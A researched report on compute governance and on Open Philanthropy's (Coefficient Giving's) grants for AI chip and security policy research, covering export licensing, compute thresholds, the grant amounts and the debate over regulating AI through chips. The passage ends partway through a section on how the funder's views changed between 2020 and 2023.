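# Philanthropic funding of compute governance and AI security policy research

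## What is compute governance, and who has paid to study it?

Compute governance means steering AI development by tracking, restricting or setting conditions on access to compute. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, together with the specialised chips that supply it. Compute governance became a major policy issue in October 2022, when the United States barred the sale of the most capable AI chips to Chinese organisations. Much of the research comes from a small circle of think tanks and university centres. One philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), has supported many of them.

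### Why AI needs so many chips

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer sets these weights by repeatedly predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text or other data, measuring its error and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, which is measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total for a whole training run is the model's training compute.

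An Nvidia H100, the chip analysts use as a yardstick, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, but a real training run gets perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, one H100 would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, a figure that appeared in a 2023 US executive order. Thirty thousand H100s working together would need about three months.

Developers pay for more compute because it has made their models better. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that the training compute of notable models had doubled roughly every six months since 2010. Chip performance per dollar doubled only about every two years, so most of the growth came from buying more chips. The spending is based on scaling laws, which describe how a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and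 model size increase. These laws are less reliable for predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 17 times as many as two years earlier. On the assumptions above, these chips could perform 10^26 operations in under two days if OpenAI used them all for one job. In practice, about half of the company's compute in 2025 went to serving its users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's total stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026.

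Few firms can supply any of this. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Production* shows that Nvidia designs the chips behind more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and that Google and Amazon account for much of the rest. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates the logic wafers that do the computing and joins them to stacks of high-speed memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies memory as the tightest constraint since 2025 and reports that four American chip designers took nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of that year. The Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that chipmakers use to print the finest circuits. ASML says it has never shipped one to China, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure*.

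Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use. Renting matters for policy because a foreign customer can use a chip that never leaves an American data centre.

Training a model produces a set of weights that fits in a computer file. Running one copy of the model may take only a few dozen chips. Anyone who copies the file can therefore run the model without having paid to train it.

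Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are a better target for regulation than data, algorithms or talent, for four reasons. Large clusters are detectable because they fill industrial buildings and draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes. Chips are excludable, meaning their owner can stop other people from using them. They are quantifiable because anyone can count them and look up their speed. The supply chain also runs through a handful of companies. Algorithms are much harder to restrict. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to limit access to the RSA encryption method.

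The same paper acknowledges several limits of compute governance. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, some dangerous specialised models need little of it, and a country cut off from foreign chips has a strong incentive to build its own. Satellites can spot a data centre but can't show what software it runs, and finding that out raises privacy concerns. Four of the paper's 19 authors worked at GovAI, a group with Open Philanthropy funding, and five at OpenAI, so the standard case for compute governance does not come from disinterested parties.

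### How a US export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip export rules. It tells exporters to check first whether the Export Administration Regulations cover an item, then where the item falls on the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of controlled good a code, and finally whether any prohibition applies to the export. If the export needs a licence, the exporter must apply and wait for a decision. According to BIS guidance from 2008, reviewers weigh the item, its destination, its end use and the reliability of each party, and they often consult other departments.

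A licence requirement therefore falls short of a ban. An applicant's chances depend heavily on the review policy, which sets how officials must approach an application. An applicant should expect refusal under a "presumption of denial", while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for sales to China and Macau. Under the new policy, the chip must already be on sale in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test it before export, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers.

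Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) adds that the presumption of denial still applies to H200s that travel to China from a third country. An H200 shipped to Shanghai from Singapore therefore faces a presumption of denial that an identical one shipped from California does not. The wording of a review policy can matter as much as the list of controlled goods.

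### Four levers

Export controls are the oldest of the four policy levers that concern AI compute and its products. They require exporters to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad, and can cover components and factory equipment as well as finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-speed memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before a new round of US controls nearly ended those sales. The weakness of export controls is that the exporting government has little control over where a chip goes or what it computes after a lawful sale.

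A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a domestic developer has a legal duty. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was lower, at 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such a threshold identifies models that deserve scrutiny without banning any training, and it uses a number developers can calculate in advance. That number is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and it goes out of date. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues knew of no public model above 10^26.

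Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions built into a chip or its firmware that enforce a rule about the chip's use or help to verify compliance. The one closest to becoming law is location verification, which checks that a chip is in or near the place where its exporter says it is. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026, under which periodic audits at the buyer's premises would count as such a mechanism. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that inspections on a predictable timetable give a smuggler time to move the evidence.

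In November 2026 negotiators were considering the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defence bill to which Congress often attaches other measures. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of bills restricting chip sales to China. Members of the committee want those bills included in the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed the news from Politico.

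Security for model weights protects the models that chips are used to train. The developer and the companies that host its models must keep out hackers and watch for dishonest insiders. Strictly speaking, this is a separate field related to compute governance, but the two depend on each other. A rival who steals the weights of a leading model gets something that export controls were meant to make hard to build. The thief would still need thousands of chips to serve the model to a large public, so chip controls still have some effect after a theft.

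### The funder and the groups it supports

Coefficient Giving finds and recommends grants on behalf of wealthy donors. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. The couple has given more than $4 billion through the organisation, to causes ranging from malaria vaccines to farm animal welfare, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

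Coefficient Giving's change of name on 18 November 2025 marked a search for more donors. Contributors other than Good Ventures supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. This makes influence harder to trace, because another donor may now fund a grant that Coefficient Giving recommends. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, stated that funding might come from Good Ventures or any of more than 20 other philanthropists. It listed compute governance and cybersecurity for model weights among the eligible topics, along with legal research, company policy and international agreements.

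Five research groups account for much of the work on chips and weights:

- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in Washington in 2019 and studies how new technologies bear on national security.
- RAND is a far older and larger non-profit research institution, with a long history of work for the US military.
- The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank specialising in defence and foreign policy.
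- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) grew out of a team at Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit that Open Philanthropy also hired to study AI governance.
- The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) started inside Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and later became independent.

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a post from 2020, already lists grants for work at CSET, RAND, CNAS and GovAI.

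"Funded group" here means an organisation with a documented grant from the funder, and does not imply that the funder directed the work. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, say their organisation deliberately funds people who disagree with it and with one another. They cite two papers on whether AI language models help people to make biological weapons. Both came from groups the organisation had funded, one of them RAND, and their findings supported opposite answers. The funder chose this example itself, and choosing whom to fund is a kind of influence even if the funder never edits a draft. Still, the example is some evidence against the idea that a grant determines a group's conclusions.

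### Four grades of evidence

A grant and a paper about chips are easy to document. Whether a policy followed from them is much harder to establish, and the evidence comes in four grades:

1. The idea appeared in print before the policy did.
2. Documents, or officials' own words, show that officials used the research.
3. People from the funded group helped to write the policy.
4. The policy would probably not have existed without the research.

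A hypothetical case shows the difference between the first grade and the fourth. In March, a think tank publishes a paper urging the government to make exporters report the serial number of every AI chip they sell abroad. In October, the government issues that rule. The paper's authors can truthfully tell their donors that the paper came first. But officials may have settled on serial numbers in January, after customs officers opened a crate of relabelled chips, and spent the next nine months drafting the rule. The paper's lead author may also have picked up the idea at a conference where one of those officials spoke. In that case, the rule would have come out in October even without the paper.

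A congressional aide may use an idea from a report without citing it, so few citations are weak evidence that the research had no effect. Even when research did have an effect, crediting the funder requires evidence that the work depended on the grant, because an established institution might have written the same paper with someone else's money.

Good evidence for the first three grades can still leave the fourth open. Open Philanthropy's 2020 post begins with a precedent the organization found inspiring, the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991, which paid for securing and dismantling Soviet nuclear weapons. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had funded a task force that produced a report on the danger, by Ash Carter and others, who briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar shortly before publication. Nunn later said that the report had "an astounding effect", and Carter stayed after the briefing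 to draft the legislation with Senate staff. Yet a footnote to the post quotes Carter's recollection that the two senators and their aides were already "working on a similar scheme". The report may well have sped up the law or shaped its details, but Open Philanthropy's own evidence doesn't establish whether the law would have passed without it.

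## How much money went to this research, and to whom?

Between 2019 and 2025, Open Philanthropy committed about $204 million to the five main research groups and to four smaller projects on chips or security. CSET received half of the money. Less than 4% of the total went to grants whose stated purpose was compute, chips or the security of AI and similar technology. Recipients could spend most of the rest on a wide range of work, so the grant records don't show how much of it paid for research on compute.

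### The grants

The amounts below come mainly from the grant pages of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Several of GovAI's dates come from *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI*, an entry in Longterm Wiki's online database. On many of these pages, "security" means national security, as it does in CSET's name. In the fifth column, the word is counted only where it means protecting chips, AI systems or similar technology.

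| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Names compute or technical security? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Jan 2019 | $55,000,000 | Launch the centre, over five years | No | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | Jan 2021 | $8,000,000 | General support | No | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | Aug 2021 | $38,920,000 | General support, over three years | No | Good Ventures |
| RAND | Apr 2023 | $5,500,000 | Policy training and a research fund | No | Good Ventures |
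| RAND | Oct 2023 | $10,500,000 | Training, research fund, graduate school, China centre | No | Good Ventures |
| RAND | Apr 2024 | $2,500,000 | Policy training and a research fund | No | Good Ventures |
| RAND | Jul 2024 | $5,000,000 | Emerging technology initiatives | No | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | Aug 2024 | $6,000,000 | Technology and Security Policy Center | No | Good Ventures |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2,500,000 | Same four uses as in October 2023 | No | Good Ventures |
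| RAND | Various | $17,400,000 | Biosecurity ($14 million) and a forecasting platform ($3.4 million) | No | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures |
| GovAI | May 2020 | $450,000 | General support | No | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | Dec 2021 | $2,537,600 | Building the field of AI governance, over two years | No | Good Ventures |
| GovAI | 2022 | $19,200 | Research assistant | No | Open Philanthropy |
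| GovAI | Sep 2022 | $50,532 | Workshop on compute governance | Compute | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | May 2023 | $3,000,000 | General support | No | Good Ventures |
| GovAI | Oct 2024 | $2,500,000 | General support | No | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | Nov 2024 | $1,000,000 | General support, in two grants | No | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | Feb 2025 | $3,436,820 | General support ($2,995,207) and field-building ($441,613) | No | Open Philanthropy |
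| GovAI | Jun 2025 | $2,800,000 | General support | No | Good Ventures |
| IAPS | Jan 2024 | $3,011,895 | Salaries and operating costs | Compute, as one of the group's subjects | Good Ventures |
| IAPS | Apr 2024 | $828,049 | Salaries and operating costs | Compute, as one of the group's subjects | Good Ventures |
| IAPS | Apr 2025 | $11,510,081 | General support, over two years | Compute, as one of the group's subjects | Good Ventures |
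| CNAS | Various | $242,281 | Planning, a working group on military AI, and Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security | No | Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | Jul 2022 | $5,149,398 | AI policy and governance, over three years | No | Good Ventures |
| CNAS | 2025 | $8,324,325 | AI policy and governance, over three years | No | Good Ventures |
| Rethink Priorities | After Mar 2022 | $154,801 | AI governance research, with a focus on hardware security features | Both | Open Philanthropy |
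| Pattern Labs | Feb 2024 | $6,800,000 | Software and analysis on the security risks of emerging technologies, over two years | Security, in broad terms | Open Philanthropy |
| Institute for Security and Technology | 2025 | $240,597 | AI chip export controls | Compute | Open Philanthropy |
| Conjecture | Jun 2025 | $223,134 | Four-week course on securing advanced AI systems | Security | Longterm Wiki |

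The $204 million is a minimum. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* mentions another grant in May 2025 but not its size, and the 2020 post on AI governance grants lists earlier RAND work for the funder that the table leaves out. Some grants are also private. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an overview of donors in the field, relies on Coefficient Giving's public grants and gives no total for the others.

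Published amounts also change. Open Philanthropy at one point listed GovAI's 2023 grant at $1.5 million, and Good Ventures later listed it at $3 million, after an update in July 2024. Totals counted from the same web pages a few months apart could therefore differ.

Sources also differ on CSET's funding. An article on CSET's website puts the larger 2021 grant at $42 million, about $3 million more than Good Ventures does. Adding $42 million to the founding grant gives $97 million, which may explain the $97 million that the press reported for 2019 to 2021. If so, the press total leaves out the $8 million grant of January 2021. With that grant included, CSET's total passes $100 million, as CSET announced, whichever figure is used for the larger grant.

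### The money and Jason Matheny

About three-quarters of the $204 million went to two institutions that Jason Matheny has led. Matheny ran IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, before becoming CSET's first director. Open Philanthropy listed his possible departure among the risks of its founding grant and wrote that it would need to reconsider its support if he left. Matheny did leave for a White House post, but Open Philanthropy renewed its support in August 2021, and CSET announced the new agreement under its next director, Dewey Murdick.

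Matheny later became president of RAND, and the gifts to RAND began in 2023. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* cites Matheny's record at IARPA, CSET and the White House as a reason for the first gift. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the funder's AI governance grantmaking, had investigated the CSET grant and recommended at least four of the RAND gifts. The largest share of the money therefore reflects Muehlhauser's long-standing confidence in Matheny.

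Open Philanthropy also gave RAND unusual freedom with its gifts. An ordinary project grant pays for work that a group has proposed, but Matheny could spend this money at his discretion, and the grant pages record what he chose. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists four uses for the October 2023 gift: a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for China studies and a research fund. The fund was to produce information for policymakers about "emerging technology and security priorities", which could include AI chips but could equally include drones or gene editing.

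### Why no single total is right

General support pays for whatever an organisation does. A CSET analyst might spend one month on Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment and the next on the supply of AI graduates, and the same grant would pay for both. The grant pages don't divide the money by subject. Counting only money given for a named purpose therefore leaves out CSET and RAND, even though researchers at both wrote about chips, while counting every dollar includes RAND's biosecurity programme as compute research.

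Even when a grant names its purpose, the money may in effect pay for something else, because the grantee can redirect funds it would have spent on that purpose. If GovAI had already planned to hold its 2022 compute workshop, for example, the $50,532 grant freed that sum for other work.

Three ways of counting give very different answers.

**Grants with a named purpose** total $7.5 million, including $445,930 for the GovAI workshop, the Rethink Priorities research and the export control project. Open Philanthropy wanted the workshop to bring together experts on chip design, large-model infrastructure and governance to discuss ideas "that could reduce existential risk from artificial intelligence". The export control project will investigate why compliance fails and develop a plan for several US agencies to enforce the rules together, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's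 *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy* (2025).

Adding Conjecture's course brings the total to $669,064, and adding Pattern Labs' $6.8 million brings it to about $7.5 million. The Pattern Labs grant is a doubtful case because its description refers to emerging technologies in general, and Open Philanthropy filed it under global catastrophic risks instead of AI. IAPS is also doubtful because its grants fund the whole organisation, and the grant pages list compute governance as one of three subjects it studies. Including IAPS in full would raise the total to $22.8 million.

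The named grants plus one-fifth of the flexible money total $43.2 million. The flexible money comes to $178.5 million: $101.9 million for CSET, $32 million for RAND's technology programmes, $15.7 million for GovAI, $15.4 million for IAPS and $13.5 million for CNAS. One-fifth of that is $35.7 million, and the named grants add $7.5 million.

The one-fifth share is an assumption. If IAPS divided its effort evenly among its three subjects, its share would be a third, but that is probably too high for CSET, which covers emerging technology broadly, and for RAND, which spent some of the money on teaching and China studies. Assuming a tenth lowers the total to $25 million, and assuming a third raises it to $67 million. CSET's share affects the total most, since each ten percentage points changes it by about $10 million.

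**Everything in the table: $204 million.** This count adds RAND's money for biosecurity and forecasting, and the small CNAS grants for other purposes.

| Count | Total | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Named purpose only | $7.5 million, or $0.7 million without Pattern Labs | Leaves out nearly all the work at the large groups |
| Named purpose plus a fifth of flexible money | $43 million, with a range of $25 million to $67 million | Depends on a guessed share |
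| Everything | $204 million | Includes work unrelated to compute |

The middle figure is the best estimate, though a rough one, of what the funder spent on compute and AI security research. The largest figure is more useful for judging influence, because a donor who pays for an institution's biosecurity work has some standing with its management on other subjects too.

### How much each group depends on the funder

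CSET depends heavily on Open Philanthropy, which it describes as its ["main funder"] in its own announcement. Georgetown University does not fund it. The 2021 grant was meant to support the centre through 2025. Its other funders have given much less. The Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian philanthropy, committed $5 million over five years to CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, and its *Georgetown University* records another $275,000 in October 2024. Open Philanthropy gave about 19 times as much as these two sums combined.

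RAND as a whole could lose the money without much trouble. Its 2024 revenue was $461.5 million, according to Impala's financial profile *The RAND Corporation*, and the three technology gifts of that year came to $13.5 million, or about 3% of that. A single unit can depend far more on such gifts, however. Matheny assigned $6 million to the Technology and Security Policy Center in August 2024. The next largest documented gift to that centre is about $1 million in 2025 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*, with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

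GovAI has received at least $15.8 million from the funder. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — Compute Strategy Workshop* lists six grants from other sources since 2021, worth about $1.7 million in total. The funder therefore supplied about nine-tenths of GovAI's documented grant income, although such databases can miss contracts and private donations.

There is less evidence on IAPS, but it supports the same conclusion. Its first grant paid for salaries and operating costs, which young organisations find hardest to fund from other sources. The 2025 grant gave it about $5.8 million a year, compared with $3.8 million from all the 2024 grants combined. The grant pages don't list its other income.

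CNAS has a broader base of funders. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, which compiles US tax filings, lists $12.2 million in grants from 32 funders between 2019 and 2024. Good Ventures was the largest, with $3.5 million, or 28%. The Smith Richardson Foundation gave $2.1 million and the Carnegie Corporation $1.2 million. The filings exclude money directly from companies or governments, so the funder's share of CNAS's whole budget may be lower. That share may have grown since 2024, though, because the 2025 renewal raised the funder's support from about $1.7 million a year to $2.8 million. CNAS used part of its support for work on chip security.

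The Institute for Security and Technology had worked on AI and national security since 2017, well before its grant, which paid for one project.

### Other funders and open calls

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, has made the largest documented offer of funding specifically for chip mechanisms. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* invited technical projects, and Longview planned to distribute between $2 million and $10 million. Even the lower figure is about three times the total of Open Philanthropy's named grants excluding Pattern Labs. However, Longview's figures are planned spending, while those in the table are awards.

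The call also sought a different kind of work. Most of the funder's grants in the table support policy research and training, whereas Longview wanted prototypes that could be in use within one to five years, preferably on existing Nvidia chips. Its priorities included:

- location verification accurate to roughly 100 to 500 kilometres;
- licences that a chip must hold to run at full speed;
- limits on how fast data can leave a machine that stores model weights, which would slow the theft of a file hundreds of gigabytes in size;
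- sensors that measure power use or heat to tell whether chips are training a model or serving users.

Longview also offered to pay for tamper-resistant enclosures and for specialists to attack the designs. A separate grant of $2 million to $10 million could start an organisation that would aim, within two or three years, to build a working device able to enforce many different rules.

Longview was interested in using these devices against what it called covert adversaries, who would cheat only if they thought they could avoid detection. A device that can be broken may still be useful against them, as long as tampering is expensive or leaves traces. Longview did not expect the devices to stop a government willing to break the rules openly.

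Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals, which covered compute and security for model weights, required projects to bear on catastrophic risk from AI. A first grant would typically run for one or two years at $200,000 to $2 million a year. General support had to meet a higher standard than project funding, and the funder expected an applicant's future plans to resemble its past successes. General support lets a group choose its topics, but the funder considers the group's plans before awarding it.

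In an earlier version of the call, Open Philanthropy said that 20 or more other philanthropists might fund applications, but that each gave far less to the issue than it did and was typically interested in only a narrow subset of its recommendations. These limits made the list less useful to groups seeking an alternative to Good Ventures.

After the call closed, Coefficient Giving said it expected its AI governance giving to keep growing in 2026. It moved staff time from open applications to finding and filling gaps it considers critical, which gives its own priorities more influence over which research happens.

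New donors could eventually reduce the field's reliance on one family's foundation. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection covers all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned stock market listings. If it proves right, research on governing AI companies will have more donors, many of whom will have made their fortunes from those companies.

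## Why did the funder come to favour compute?

In 2020, Open Philanthropy had no settled list of policy goals for AI. By April 2023 its grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser had published twelve tentative ones of his own, and a third of them depended directly on chips or compute. Between those dates, researchers at GovAI and elsewhere developed the argument that chips are the most practical point at which to regulate AI. That argument probably explains much of the change, but the funder's own publications record only some of the steps that led to it.

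### A donor unsure which policies would help

In Open Philanthropy's 2020 post on AI governance grants, Muehlhauser took inspiration from the Nunn–Lugar Act, whose programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles by 2013. He drew only the lesson that governing a technology well can greatly reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. He said he was not comparing AI to loose warheads or calling for urgent AI arms control.

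The funder was concerned about "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution. Muehlhauser could not say which policies would make its arrival safer. Stricter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or they might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. Faster progress might bring economic growth that makes politics less hostile, or it might leave too little time for safety work. He called this "sign uncertainty" because the funder did not know whether achieving a goal would have a positive or negative effect.

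He illustrated the cost with two imaginary grants of $1 million. One has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60% chance of achieving nothing:

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit

The other has the same chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing equal harm:

0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 0 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit

Success is still twice as likely as harm, but the expected benefit has halved. This matters for "hits-based giving", in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. The funder can tolerate grants that achieve nothing, but harmful grants cancel out its successes.

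The same figures may also explain why the funder would pay for research before advocacy. If a study could show in advance which policies would do harm, the funder could drop them and return to an expected 40 units. Perfect information would therefore be worth 20 units in this example. Real studies offer much less certainty, and governments may ignore them.

Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of goals because its expectations were still changing. Its grants supported research into how AI might develop, training for people entering the field, and advice to governments from CSET and others. They also supported a few goals it was confident in, such as better ways to establish that an AI system is safe. He did not name compute among these goals, but his list of work that Open Philanthropy considered helpful included Saif Khan's 2020 analysis of semiconductor supply chains.

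### The argument for chips

Tim Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, had already made an early version of the case in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He observed that researchers were learning to use computing in place of scarce data, for example by having a program practise a game against copies of itself or a robot learn in a simulation. Such methods made chips more important. Hwang also argued that chip production was more centralised than software or data, easier to monitor and harder to move out of a government's reach. He named export controls among the available tools.

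Hwang wrote about unemployment, privacy and US–Chinese rivalry as much as about AI safety. He warned that the advantage might not last, because dependence on hardware would encourage researchers to find methods that needed less of it.

Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 paper is the fullest statement of the case, put similar observations into an argument with roughly these steps:

1. Developers need a very large amount of compute to train the most capable general models.
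2. Governments can detect, withhold and count AI chips, which come from only a few firms.
3. Governments can therefore find out about the training of such models, set conditions on it or prevent it.

The paper rated compute high on all these properties, and data, algorithms and talent no higher than medium on any of them. These ratings are judgements, but chips do differ physically from algorithms. Two laboratories can't both use the full capacity of one chip at the same time, whereas a thousand can use the same published algorithm.

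Sastry and colleagues also explained why regulating the use of finished models would not be enough. A copy that runs on only a few dozen chips is hard to find. Even a small deployment can cause large harm, because if a model designs a new pathogen once, its user can share the design. Training, by contrast, happens in a few places and takes months.

The argument is about what governments could do, and whether they should do it depends on how they would use the power. The paper's authors disagreed considerably about which of their own policy options were desirable.

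### How much compute does dangerous AI need?

Peter Barnett estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, has doubts about compute governance but would like it to work, because he wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development.

His main worry is better training methods. He cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. The right policy could be completely different at each end of that range. Suppose a model takes 30,000 H100s three months to train today. At a factor of 3, a developer could match it in three years with about 1,100 of the same chips, which is still a substantial purchase. At a factor of 60, about eight chips, the number Nvidia sells in a single server,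 would be enough within two years.

Sastry and colleagues reply that better methods help the leaders too. As long as more compute keeps producing better models, the best model at any time will still come from one of the few developers with the most chips. Governments can therefore keep monitoring the most advanced models even as last year's abilities spread.

This reply works if the danger comes from having a more capable model than others, as it might in a military contest, but it is much weaker if the danger comes from a model reaching a certain level of ability. A model that could help a terrorist build a weapon remains dangerous after a better model appears. Compute governance can delay the spread of such an ability and give defenders time to prepare, but it can't prevent the spread indefinitely.

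Some dangerous systems may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute of general models such as GPT-4. Changing an existing model takes even less compute. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), such fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Developers can also use a large model's outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities, a technique called distillation. Controls on chips therefore limit who can create a powerful general model much more than they limit what people do with its weights afterwards.

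### Compute after training

Developers also improve results by using more compute each time they run a model, a process called inference. OpenAI charts reproduced in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* show the company's o1 model scoring higher on a mathematics competition as it used more compute per answer. A regulator who looked only at the compute used to train o1 would miss this gain.

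GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that the assumptions behind rules on training compute may be breaking down. Goemans (2026) adds that post-training enhancements can improve a system's abilities without any advance in the underlying model. Simply measuring inference instead would not solve the problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that more efficient algorithms will also reduce the compute needed to run a highly capable model, so a regulator who looks for today's level of use will miss equally capable models that need less compute.

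These objections weaken the case for legal thresholds based on training compute more than the case for controlling the chips themselves. A developer who relies on heavy inference still needs hardware, and Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of inference might be possible only on large clusters that governments would already be monitoring.

Other effects are mixed. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* concludes that rapid growth in the compute used to serve users would make it somewhat less important to secure model weights, because a thief would need more compute to make full use of them. The same growth could reduce the need for power-intensive data centres, which are the easiest for governments to detect.

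### Can governments find and withhold the chips?

In June 2023, Lennart Heim, then at GovAI, roughly estimated on the 80,000 Hours podcast (*Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*) that fewer than 100 organisations in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were using more than a thousand chips for months at a time. A regulator could keep track of a group that small. But when asked whether it would be practical to stop others from gathering so much compute, Heim called it an open question and expected any system to begin with voluntary participation.

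The count relies on developers training in large, visible clusters. Some may split the work among many smaller sites connected over long distances. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes how developers who want to avoid regulation could arrange their hardware to escape registration and monitoring. Distributed training would make their work harder to detect even if the total compute stayed the same.

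Barnett considers several responses. Governments could limit the memory of unregistered clusters, require smaller clusters to register, or ask internet providers to look for unusual data traffic between sites. Capable adversaries might disguise the traffic, and registering smaller clusters would bring more ordinary users under surveillance. Sastry and colleagues point out that distributed training would probably remain extremely expensive, so it would help a rich company or a government far more than a small group.

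The concentration of chip production is the strongest part of the argument. Barnett considers newly made chips much easier to track than chips already sold, because so few factories make them, and notes that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Once chips are in circulation, smuggled ones leave no formal record, and governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres. Concentrated production therefore gives governments the most leverage if they start keeping records before the chips leave the factory.

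### The danger of concentrated power

A government that can decide who trains powerful AI has a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues warn that officials could use it to suppress dissent or entrench their own position, and that companies could try to use the rules against competitors. Hackers could also target a remote off-switch. A spy who obtained a central record of training runs would learn which laboratories were ahead and how much they were spending.

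This objection, unlike the technical ones, becomes stronger as compute governance becomes more effective. If chips are the best point of control, whoever controls them can do the most harm. Better algorithms make the problem worse, because a regulator must monitor ever smaller clusters to keep catching dangerous training. A system designed for a few dozen companies could end up covering universities and ordinary businesses.

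Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting consumer hardware from controls, protecting private data, regularly reviewing the list of controlled technology and adding legal safeguards. Exempting small users limits the danger of abuse, but if the compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling, some of that training will eventually escape control.

Concentration also exists without regulation. Hwang expected that replacing data with compute would favour large technology companies, which already had the chips. A public authority over compute could restrain or strengthen those companies, depending on who influenced it. A funder worried that a policy might do more harm than good therefore has reason to care about its design as much as its feasibility.

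### How the view hardened between 2020 and 2023

Muehlhauser was still deeply uncertain in 2021. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, he reported that hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people had produced very little agreement on which goals would do more good than harm, or even on whether slower AI progress would be safer. He thought there might be less consensus than a few years earlier.

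Yet chips had become more prominent in his thinking. He expected many of the decisive choices about AI to fall to national governments, technology firms with very large amounts of compute and perhaps a few semiconductor companies, such as TSMC and ASML. He also named CSET's research on semiconductor supply chains among the work he had found most informative since 2015.

Over the next two years, the research and the funder's interest in it developed together:

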